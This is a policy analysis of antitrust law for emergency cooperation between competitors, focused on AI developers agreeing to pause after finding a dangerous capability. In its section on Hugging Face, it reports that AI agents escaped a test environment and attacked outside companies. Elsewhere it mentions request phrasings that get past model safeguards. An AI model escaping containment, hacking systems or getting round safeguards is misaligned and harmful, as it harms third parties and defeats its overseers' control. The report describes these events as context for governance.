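An unused procedure, such as New Zealand's provisional approvals, can also mean that companies did not need it. A regulator could learn more by recording every enquiry and, when a company does not apply, asking what it did instead. Companies' lawyers are unlikely to admit to an unlawful agreement, so the regulator would probably have to promise not to use the answers as evidence, and might lose a case as a result. If the answers show that companies feared private suits, only a change in the law will solve the problem, and that change will take away the right to damages from customers harmed by the cooperation.

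### The academic dispute over pandemic cooperation

In June 2020 two papers by European academics argued that the authorities should not have relaxed the rules at all.

Ormosi and Stephan were responding to the UK regulator's promise not to act against necessary cooperation. They thought supermarket shelves were empty because retailers and the government had failed to stop panic buying. Supermarkets could trade their surpluses with each other, and suppliers would produce more if supermarkets bid up the prices they paid. Ormosi and Stephan argued that coordination might make supply more stable only by raising prices and reducing sales. They also argued that companies have an interest in higher prices and lower output, the opposite of what the public wants in a shortage, and that supermarkets might seek an exemption to avoid competing on reliability.

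Their point about incentives is strong, and it is a good reason to keep prices out of these agreements and have officials present at the discussions. The argument that higher prices would bring more supply is weaker over a few weeks. Some factories can add a shift, but the antibody makers needed several months to prepare a factory for a new product. Supermarkets that want to trade surplus stock first have to find out who has it, and they wanted permission partly to do that.

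In *Corona Crisis Cartels*, Schinkel and d'Ailly (2020) saw little reason to expect that agreements between rivals would produce more protective equipment or distribute it more fairly. They noted that crisis cartels have traditionally dealt with too much supply, whereas the pandemic created too much demand. They suspected that the authorities cared more about their public image than about results, and feared that relaxing the cartel rules would weaken the authorities just as many markets were becoming more concentrated.

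Their distinction between surplus and shortage also limits what critics can prove from history. Ormosi and Stephan cited studies suggesting that cartels prolonged the Great Depression, but those cartels operated when demand was too low. The Hawaiian airlines likewise had too many seats. Their agreement is good evidence that high prices can persist after cooperation ends, but much weaker evidence about whether rivals can relieve a shortage together. The American rifle makers who pooled their steel orders during the Second World War are a better example of that.

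Regulators and some lawyers who advise companies supported wider latitude. Norton Rose Fulbright's *To save competition rethinking exceptions to the ban on cartels* went further than any of the authorities. The law firm suggested that competitors might in some cases need to agree to pass higher costs on to their customers, and that this could work better than state aid because business customers would pay instead of taxpayers. But those customers would probably pass much of the cost on to the public, and a regulator would find it difficult to distinguish cost-recovery agreements from ordinary price fixing. Costa-Cabral, Hancher and colleagues were more cautious. They wanted collusion to remain an enforcement priority during the pandemic and recommended that authorities also watch for excessive prices.

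Regulators have published little that helps settle the dispute. The ACCC's 2021 review, for example, did not measure the agreements' effects on supply or prices. Schinkel and d'Ailly thought researchers could learn a lot from the episode about whether such cartels work. To do so, researchers would need to know what companies did under each approval, and to compare deliveries and prices with those in similar places or for similar products that the agreement did not cover. Regulators could require companies, as a condition of future approvals, to keep these figures from the first day and release them after the emergency. This would mean some extra paperwork for the companies, and some might be reluctant to take part if the figures could later help someone sue them.

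## What AI developers would need to agree after finding a dangerous capability

The Hawaiian airlines had permission to agree on how many seats they would offer. Some AI developers want permission for an agreement that looks similar, on how quickly they train and release new models. They want it because a new model might cause severe harm, for example by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. A developer makes a dangerous capability discovery when it finds that one of its models can do this.

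Depending on the danger, a developer that finds a dangerous capability may only need to warn its competitors, or every developer with a similar model may need to withhold it. Antitrust law treats a warning very differently from an agreement to withhold models, so a plan for "cooperating on safety" is too vague for a lawyer to assess or a regulator to approve.

### From a warning to a pause

| Conduct | What one company can do alone | US antitrust risk |
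|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals of a technical danger | All of it | Low, if the warning stays technical |
| Testing one another's models | Hire outside testers, or give the government access | Fairly low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Agreeing on common safeguards before release | Adopt and publish its own safeguards | Moderate, and higher if the safeguards decide who can sell |
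| Agreeing to delay release or training | Delay its own models | High, and possibly illegal per se |

A developer can warn others about a dangerous capability without making an agreement with them. If it discovers that a certain way of phrasing requests gets its model to write working attack software, it can tell its competitors how the method works and how to block it, and it can also tell the government. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity problems with the industry's voluntary help, and that the White House announced one called "Gold Eagle" on 14 July. The antitrust risk comes from including unnecessary detail in the warning. If the developer adds that it has moved its release from March to June, and its competitors reply with their own dates,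 they are exchanging commercial plans.

When developers test one another's models, they can find dangers that a model's own developer missed. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025 on models they had already released. Testing an unreleased model gives a competitor much more information, including how capable the next product is and how close it is to being finished. Using an independent tester avoids most of this problem. So does the government review in the June order, which asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

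The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give some protection to companies that want to do safety research together. Courts judge a joint venture covered by the Act under the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the agencies can limit its liability to actual rather than treble damages. The Act suits a shared laboratory better than an agreement to stop work, and Holland & Knight consider it only partial protection for agreements on pacing.

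Common safeguards are harder to judge. Developers might agree not to sell any model that can attack computer networks until it has passed a particular set of tests. This would stop a careless developer from taking customers from a careful one. But *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral in July 2026, pointed out that whoever writes the tests has some control over when competitors can sell. The largest developers could easily afford tests that cost US$20 million, but the expense might put a small one out of business. The risk to competition is lower if the tests are public, anyone can take them, and each company decides for itself when to release a model that has passed.

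The last item in the table most resembles a cartel. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction, and that a safety justification would probably not save the agreement if the court found its sole purpose was to restrict production. The law firm contrasts an agreement to slow capability development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would look much better to a court but would not guarantee that any company slowed down.

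A developer that finds a dangerous capability can pause by itself, but it may be willing to do so only if its competitors pause too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month delay would cost it US$200 million if competitors also waited, but US$1 billion if they carried on and took its customers. It might accept the smaller loss and refuse the larger one. One company's pause also doesn't remove the danger if other companies' models have the same capability. Regulators are wary of such agreements because companies in an ordinary cartel also lose less by holding back a product when their rivals do the same, so a regulator cannot tell a safety agreement from a cartel by looking at what the companies save.

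### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described an early version of such an agreement in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme has five steps.

1. Developers evaluate their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
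3. The other developers are told of the discovery and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of the scheme and thought the need to avoid breaching antitrust law was one of the main obstacles to it. The legal risk differs a good deal between versions.

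| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on each developer | Lowest risk without legislation, if each company really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to each other | Highest risk, because competitors agree to stop work |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if one auditor finds that any participant's model has failed | Less exchange of secrets, but still an agreement to stop work |
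| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | Little risk for conduct the law requires |

The shared auditor is attractive because competitors do not need to see each other's models, and a developer cannot easily hide a failed test. But a court would look at what the companies had promised. If they had all agreed to stop when the auditor told them to, the auditor's involvement would not make their decisions to stop independent.

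Voluntary pausing can also become an agreement. Companies have probably not broken the law if one announces a pause and the others follow because they are worried about the same danger, but they may have if their chief executives arranged the announcements together, even informally.

Under the pausing agreement and the shared auditor, a company with a safe model may have to stop because a rival's model failed a test. That makes sense only if the two models are similar enough to share the danger. A badly designed test could also halt an industry for no reason. The agreement would therefore need to define "related work" narrowly, and preferably someone other than the competitors would decide what it covers.

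A legal requirement to pause avoids the antitrust problem because developers don't have to agree with each other, but it needs a government willing to impose it. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

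In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and it asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to vetted partners. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls and that one company sued. A government can act faster than competitors can negotiate, but an order with a doubtful legal basis may not last long enough for anyone to fix the danger.

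### Cleaner cars and the limits of technical cooperation

The closest precedent for safety cooperation turning into a cartel is a case about diesel cars. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine because it revealed the cartel.

Engineers from the German car makers had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans exhaust gases by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can make a car's exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and shared an understanding of how much AdBlue the average car would use. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

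This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, and no company had fixed a price. The Commission reduced the fines partly because the question was new. It also told the companies that it had no concerns about several parts of their cooperation, including standardising the AdBlue filler neck, discussing AdBlue quality standards and developing dosing software together.

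Competitors can therefore work together on safety equipment, but they get into legal trouble when they agree on how good the product will be. AI developers thus have a reason to agree on minimum safeguards that any of them can exceed. If three developers agree to run at least 500 tests of whether a model would help someone with biological weapons, each is still free to run 2,000 and advertise the fact. If they agree that nobody will run more than 500, because extra testing makes the others look bad, they repeat the car companies' mistake.

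Unlike the car makers, who held back a benefit to the public to save themselves trouble and expense, developers in a pacing agreement would hold back a product to protect the public. But capability is part of a model's quality. If developers agree to delay a model that is better at finding software bugs, customers lose that improvement, even if the reason is good. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, raised this risk of collusion on quality in the 2026 debate. It is a serious objection to a general slowdown, but a much weaker one to a short delay to repair a specific fault.

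### Hugging Face and Amodei's request

Two events in 2026 turned coordinated pausing from a research proposal into a request to the US government.

In July, around 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said it was responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

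Holland & Knight describes the Hugging Face attack as the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and slowing its other development work, which it could do without its competitors' agreement. The incident therefore supports quick warnings and more careful testing more than it supports a joint pause, although Anthropic's disclosure suggests that several developers had similar weaknesses to fix.

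On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers were increasingly using AI to build better AI, and that safety research could not keep up. Holland & Knight summarise his plan in three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would eventually extend that coordination to other countries.

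Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for other developers. The antitrust problem begins with the second step, when developers make agreements with each other. They might agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate must undergo specified safety checks before further training or release. They might also agree to restrict the computing power used for training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

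Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express reported. Such a waiver would not necessarily cover agreements the companies reached in those conversations. Two developers might lawfully discuss how a training method makes a model harder to control, and still break the law by agreeing that neither will use it before next summer. Amodei seems to have recognised that pacing development would take more than conversations, since he also wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions as ways forward.

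### The dispute over a waiver

Much of the disagreement that followed arose because people were discussing different kinds of conduct. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI risks for several weeks and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about safety. He compared the talks to competing airlines helping each other avoid accidents, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. Lehane was probably right about the talks he described. Airlines share accident data, but they don't normally agree to postpone new routes until all of them are ready.

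Two former enforcers also thought existing law was enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that those laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, likewise saw more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

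Khan's argument works well when the danger is in one company's product and somebody can make that company fix it. It works less well if the law applies only after the harm, or if a developer that delays its model loses its customers to one that doesn't. Kanter's position does not specify which safety cooperation counts as legitimate, so a lawyer advising on a six-month joint pause would find it hard to rely on his general assurance that such cooperation is lawful.

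Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, was more accommodating. On 17 September he said that any leading laboratory with a concern could come in and discuss it, but none had asked for a meeting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond permission to talk.

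A meeting gives a company no protection. A business review letter would at least show applicants where the Justice Department draws the line between warnings and delays. No one had asked for one by mid-September, but that was only five days after Amodei's essay, so it tells us little. Still, a company that says antitrust law prevents urgent safety work should be able to describe that work to the officials who enforce the law.

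The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was the most hostile of the officials. He said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a law firm's article republished by Mondaq. He suspected large AI companies of seeking both rules that would keep out challengers and permission to work together. He was giving a personal opinion, and said the President would set federal policy. President Trump had already dismissed the executives' calls for a slowdown.

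Ferguson's suspicion makes most sense if both requests succeed. If the four largest developers paused for six months while smaller ones carried on, the smaller companies would have a chance to catch up, so the pause alone would not protect the leaders. But the smaller companies could not use that chance if the law also required every developer to pass tests that only the leaders could afford. A regulator could reduce this danger by approving a pause only if the participants did not make outsiders join it or lobby together for rules that would bind outsiders.

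Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere has a commercial reason to object because it competes with these companies, but regulators also most need to hear from smaller competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

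David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, made the most useful argument for developers who want to agree on a delay without new legislation. He argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe can be lawful as "ancillary restraints", which are limits on competition that support a legitimate joint project and are reasonably necessary for it. Suppose two developers find the same fault in their models, assign engineers to repair it together, and agree not to release either model until the repair works. They would have a reasonable case under the rule of reason, because the delay supports the repair and ends once the repair works.

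A promise by each developer to train its next model 20 per cent more slowly for a year is different. It supports no joint project, and the main argument for it is that competition makes developers careless, which is very close to the argument the Supreme Court refused to consider in the engineers' case in 1978. Developers who want to rely on Lawrence's theory should therefore identify a specific danger, work together on fixing it, and write down what will end the delay.

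### How far the 2014 cybersecurity statement reaches

Several participants in the dispute pointed to a statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued on 10 April 2014. The agencies explained that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats would not ordinarily cause an antitrust problem. They meant technical information, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block an attack, which rarely helps a company predict its rivals' prices or output.

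The statement fits some AI warnings very well. For example, a developer could tell competitors that criminals were using a certain sequence of requests to get past its safeguards, and suggest a filter. The same reasoning probably extends to a fault that lets agents escape from a test environment. The statement is less helpful if the danger is the model's general ability, because describing that ability would also tell competitors about the developer's next product.

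The Mondaq article notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or the timing of releases. Warnings and shared defences are therefore close to what the statement addresses, joint testing is partly covered, and a pause is well outside its scope. Like a business review letter, the statement does not bind private claimants, though a court might find it persuasive.

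Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the guidance for AI. An update would be useful even if it never mentioned pauses, because the agencies could give examples of how to describe a dangerous capability without revealing a release date, and say when developers should use an independent tester. aicentral reported that the comment period on replacing the withdrawn guidelines on competitor collaborations closed in May 2026, and that the agencies had issued nothing by July.

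In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese attempts to copy their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, declined to comment on that work but said his staff monitored information sharing between AI companies. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant, but not with unlawful collaboration* (2026), he also said he was open to "creative solutions".

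### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress could give developers more certainty than the agencies can. On 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced a short bill that covers both information sharing and pauses. Its procedure for a pause would be very fast.

1. The companies identify a risk that the bill covers. These include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by countries such as China.
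2. They send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the delay or limit they propose.
3. They can then start. The bill requires no approval and sets no waiting period.

Developers could agree to delay or limit release, use, training or even testing. They could share warnings and technical help without giving notice, provided they acted in good faith. A company receiving the information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

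The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies sooner than any procedure described so far, including Australia's interim authorisation, but less strongly. It would give companies an affirmative defence, as section 708 does for voluntary agreements, so they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security. This means that at most an insubstantial part of the conduct had another purpose.

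That test could be difficult to pass. Suppose three developers pause because their new models can attack hospitals' computer systems, and one of them is also relieved because its model was behind schedule. A claimant's lawyer could use an email saying so against them. The companies would need evidence from the time of the decision that they would have paused anyway. They should keep sales staff out of the discussions, and preferably have an outside expert confirm the danger.

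The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a pause if the companies could not prove their defence, or if he could show that the pause was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. One of those risks is that a hostile country develops dangerous AI, so he might argue that the pause was letting Chinese developers catch up with American ones. This argument would be stronger against a long pause than against a delay of a few weeks.

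The bill has much weaker safeguards than most of the procedures described earlier. It sets no end date for a pause, requires no progress reports and gives smaller competitors no right to comment. It also exempts the notice from disclosure under freedom of information law, so customers might never learn why a product was late. It is sensible to keep the details of a weapon risk secret, but much harder to justify hiding the existence of a year-long agreement. Congress could require the companies to renew their notice every 30 days and publish a summary once the danger had passed, neither of which would delay the start of an urgent pause.

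Banks and Schiff presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat Chinese Espionage*, listed its main provisions without mentioning agreements to delay training or release. It also said the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. In the bill's text, these prohibitions limit only the exemption for sharing information and assistance. A price-fixing agreement would probably fail the exclusive purpose test anyway, but applying the prohibitions to pauses as well would be safer.

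The supporters quoted in the announcement included Google, several AI safety groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Gail Slater, Assefi's predecessor at the Antitrust Division, accepted that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was well designed to limit that risk. Nearly all the supporters quoted spoke about threats and security, so their support is weaker evidence that they would accept an industry-wide slowdown.

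### The House version and the defence bill

Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption in the House in June, as an amendment to a larger bill. The differences between the two texts would matter to developers planning a pause.

| | Latta amendment, June 2026 | Banks–Schiff bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it exempts for a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinating or entering into agreements |
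| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| When companies lose the protection | If either agency determines that they acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | If they cannot prove their defence, or, in a case for an injunction, if the Attorney General shows that overall risk would rise |

A claimant could argue that the wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) protects the discussions about a delay but not the delay itself. The Senate wording closes that gap. The House version also lets either agency remove the protection by its own determination, which gives companies less certainty but gives the public a quicker way to end an abuse.

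The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us (2026). A similar exemption may have a better chance in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived further negotiations.

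By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers were still working to agree on a single text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* in the autumn, and the contents still seemed undecided in early December.

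The administration encouraged companies to meet without clearly protecting them from antitrust liability. On 29 September several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to meet regularly and establish safety standards. They also promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company can carry out most of these measures alone, but the joint standards carry more antitrust risk. Courts have allowed immunity when a federal agency compels and supervises cooperation, but the President's support for a voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify.

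Ferguson also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and became a vice chair of the White House's task force on AI. A developer proposing a pause would have to persuade an official who was already investigating part of its industry. The proposal could still be approved, since the Australian regulator cleared fuel companies to cooperate in March 2026 while it was investigating them, but the investigation gives developers more reason to keep a proposal narrow.

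As of early December, there was no public sign that the Justice Department had updated the cybersecurity guidance or received a business review request about an AI pause. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection at all. If the final defence bill contains an exemption, developers should check whether it covers an agreement to delay or only discussions about one.

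## A dangerous capability case taken through each procedure

No competition authority is known to have ruled on a pacing agreement, so the fairest way to compare the procedures is to apply each one to the same hypothetical case.

On day 0, a Monday, an AI developer called Alder finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs hospital networks without human help. Alder suspects that the new models of two rivals, Birch and Cedar, can do the same, because they published similar scores on public tests. All three companies are American, and they also sell in Australia and Europe. They want to:

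- share their technical findings at once;
- test one another's models by day 3;
- hold back their new models until day 14, while they build a safeguard;
- put off larger training runs until day 60, while they find out whether the safeguard would work on stronger models.

### How long each approval would take

The table adds two days of preparation to the decision times from earlier emergencies, assuming that the three companies' lawyers can agree on a plan and file it by Wednesday. That is optimistic, and each extra day of preparation would delay every approval by a day.

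| Procedure | Decision time in the precedents | Protection starts | Release hold left | Training hold left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian interim authorisation | 2 business days (median) | Day 4 | 10 days | 56 days |
| Commission comfort letter | 2 to 6 days | Day 4 to 8 | 6 to 10 days | 52 to 56 days |
| US letter, on the 2020 timetable | 5 to 8 days | Day 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 days | 50 to 53 days |
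| Australian declaration route | About 35 days from the Act to the first exemption | Day 37, unless backdated | None | 23 days |
| US letter, on the ordinary targets | 60 to 90 days | Day 62 to 92 | None | None |
| US voluntary agreement | About 3 months to 157 days | Day 92 to 159 | None | None |

Several of these figures are optimistic. The Australian median comes mostly from industries the regulator's staff understood. The regulator's slowest pandemic grant took 11 business days, and at that pace Alder's grant would come on about day 17. Both comfort letters concerned projects the Commission was already running. The seven-day American procedure covered only COVID-19, so the Justice Department would first have to announce a new one.

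The Australian declaration route may be faster than its only precedent suggests, because that fuel crisis was already months old when the law passed. The Treasurer could sign a declaration in a day, and the regulator could backdate its approval to day 0. But the developers would have to start their joint holds without knowing whether either would happen.

The waiting periods alone rule out a new voluntary agreement. If the official completed the ten days of consultation that the U.S. Code requires before giving the seven days' notice of a drafting meeting, the first meeting would be on day 19, five days after the release hold was due to end.

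### What each developer can do alone

None of the approvals arrives by day 3, so the developers have to start with steps that need no approval. Alder can send its rivals a technical warning on day 0. All three can give their models to the same independent tester, which would report each company's results only to that company and tell the others only whether they share the fault. Each can also hold back its own model and training runs, provided it decides by itself.

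Even the warning may be slow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that in-house lawyers often cannot let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, because the law is too unclear. The article was written by people who helped to shape the Banks–Schiff bill, so they have a reason to stress the problem. OpenAI, however, has said it can discuss safety with rivals without a waiver. Alder could avoid the delay by having its lawyers approve a standard warning form before any emergency, with no space for release dates.

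If three companies pause separately, they can also appear to have agreed to do so. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions have sued the companies over an alleged deal to slow down. They allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding individually to slow down. Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit shows that companies can be sued on little evidence.

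Each developer should therefore record its reasons for pausing before it learns what the others will do. It should also avoid saying that it will pause if they do, because a claimant could present such a statement as an offer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a similar statement that Anthropic made in mid-2026.

Developers acting alone cannot be sure that the others will wait. Felstead points out that commitment, verification and consequences for defection make a pause work, and would also prove an agreement in court.

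### Four tests for each route

| Route | Does it reach future harm? | Can the authority judge the claim in time? | Can details stay secret? | Who is bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim authorisation | Yes, if a grant is "appropriate" | Only with outside experts | Partly; the decision is public | Claimants under Australian competition law |
| Australian declaration route | Yes, if harm is likely | Only with outside experts | Yes for an individual authorisation, but the declaration is public | Claimants under Australian competition law |
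| Comfort letter | Unclear without a new framework | Only with outside experts | Business secrets can | No court or claimant |
| US letter | Perhaps, but safety benefits may not count | Only with outside experts | Partly, if applicants show good cause | No claimant, state or other country |
| Voluntary agreement | Yes | Yes, if the sponsor has experts | Partly; notice of meetings is public | Nobody, but participants get a defence under US antitrust law |

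#### Harm that has not happened

Shoppers were already emptying the shelves when Australia's supermarkets applied for approval to coordinate in 2020. Alder's only evidence is test results, and if the plan works, there will never be any damage to cite.

Australian law handles this fairly well. The interim test allows the regulator to act on urgency and likely harm, although the regulator would also consider whether the market could return to its earlier state. It mostly could after a 14-day release hold. A 60-day training hold would be harder to reverse, because the three developers would have lost two months to any rival that kept training, and they would still know what they had learned about one another's models.

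An expected attack on hospitals would also qualify for a national emergency declaration. According to the Parliamentary Library, a declaration can cover an emergency that is only likely to occur, whether inside or outside Australia.

The European Commission's pandemic framework, now withdrawn, covered only shortages. Alder's question would at least count as new under the 2022 notice. The written exception in Article 101 is a bigger obstacle because it requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The hold mainly protects hospital patients, while the developers' customers bear the burden. The Commission might accept that many of those customers also use hospitals, but it would have to settle a difficult legal question within a week.

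In the United States, it is unclear whether preventing an attack counts in a pause's favour at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November 2026. One objected to letting agencies offset lost competition with safety benefits, arguing that this was outside the agencies' expertise, arguably contrary to the engineers' case, and likely to bring other social goals into antitrust law. Most of the others also opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters.

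Section 708 is the easiest to trigger, since the U.S. Code requires only a possible threat to national defence. A Lawfare article casts doubt on whether the Defense Production Act allows the President to compel developers to submit models for vetting. That doubt matters less here because agreements under Section 708 are voluntary.

#### Judging a technical claim

An authority has to believe that the models can do what Alder claims before it can approve the pause. In 2020 the Australian regulator had fuel specialists on its staff, and the Commission's health officials already knew about the shortage of sedatives. But a competition lawyer reading Alder's results would struggle to tell whether the model was unusually capable or the test network was unusually weak.

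The US Justice Department seems unlikely to want this job. In a December 2026 memo on companies' use of AI, it said it would not act as a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo covers compliance and prosecution rather than business reviews, but a department with this view would probably want another agency's finding before clearing a pause.

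The sponsor of a voluntary agreement could have its own experts. The Defense Department is a plausible sponsor. It is already turning to voluntary agreements to relieve munitions shortages, according to Developments Today's *The Pentagon is testing a more interventionist approach to industrial coordination*. It also shares responsibility with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency for the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Australian and European officials would have to get the Americans' findings from them or test the models themselves.

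#### Keeping the details secret

A description of how the model breaks into a hospital's computers would help criminals, so a sensible authority would keep it out of a public file. The pause itself is harder to hide. An Australian emergency authorisation can stay off the register until after the declaration ends, but the declaration is public. If the Treasurer declared exceptional circumstances over AI cyberattacks in the same week that three developers postponed their releases, most people would guess that the developers had agreed to pause.

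American law has more detailed rules for secret information. Section 708 allows officials to withhold classified information and trade secrets from the public transcript, but an attacker could still learn of an upcoming meeting from the Federal Register.

The rules for international oil-sharing agreements are more flexible. The U.S. Code lets organisers skip public notice of meetings during an international supply emergency, but they must still tell the Attorney General, the FTC and congressional committees. Under the text on GovInfo, nobody can use the section to keep those committees' representatives out of meetings, and they receive any required transcript within 14 days. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §640* explains that a separate law on voluntary agreements among small businesses allows publication to be withheld if the President believes it would harm national security.

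#### Private claimants and other countries

If the developers file everywhere on day 2 and every authority agrees, they would have immunity in Australia from about day 4 and letters from the Commission and the Justice Department by about day 10. A subscriber in California could still sue all three companies for treble damages, because official guidance cannot create an exemption, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes.

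The damages may be smaller than the developers fear. If 10 million people pay US$20 a month, and a 14-day delay makes the service worth 10 per cent less to them during that time, they lose about US$9 million, or US$28 million after trebling. For a 60-day delay, the trebled damages would be US$120 million. These figures are invented and leave out business customers, who might lose much more. But they suggest that a large developer could survive losing such a case, and that years of litigation and the risk of prosecution may deter it more than the damages.

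None of the approvals binds another country's authorities or makes a foreign developer pause. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that foreign developers are four to six months behind American ones, according to Just Security. A 60-day training hold would use up a third to a half of that lead if foreign developers continued at the same speed. The loss could be smaller because some Chinese developers copy the outputs of American models, which they cannot do until a model is released.

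### Why a shortage is easier to approve than a pause

When fuel companies coordinate deliveries, they can sell diesel that would otherwise sit in the wrong depot. Customers get more fuel, and the regulator can measure the benefit by counting tankers. An agreement among AI developers to hold back their models leaves customers with less, and its benefit, preventing an attack, is harder to measure.

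Abuse is also harder to detect among AI developers than among fuel companies. If fuel companies misuse their permission, prices rise or deliveries fall, which is the opposite of what they promised. AI developers promised to release new models late, so a late release doesn't show whether they are misusing theirs. A regulator would have to look beyond the market and ask how many engineers are working on the safeguard, which tests they have run and how close they are to finishing.

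Most of the emergency approvals in earlier sections aimed to raise or maintain supply. The British dairy order allowed production cuts, but it came from a minister and dealt with a surplus.

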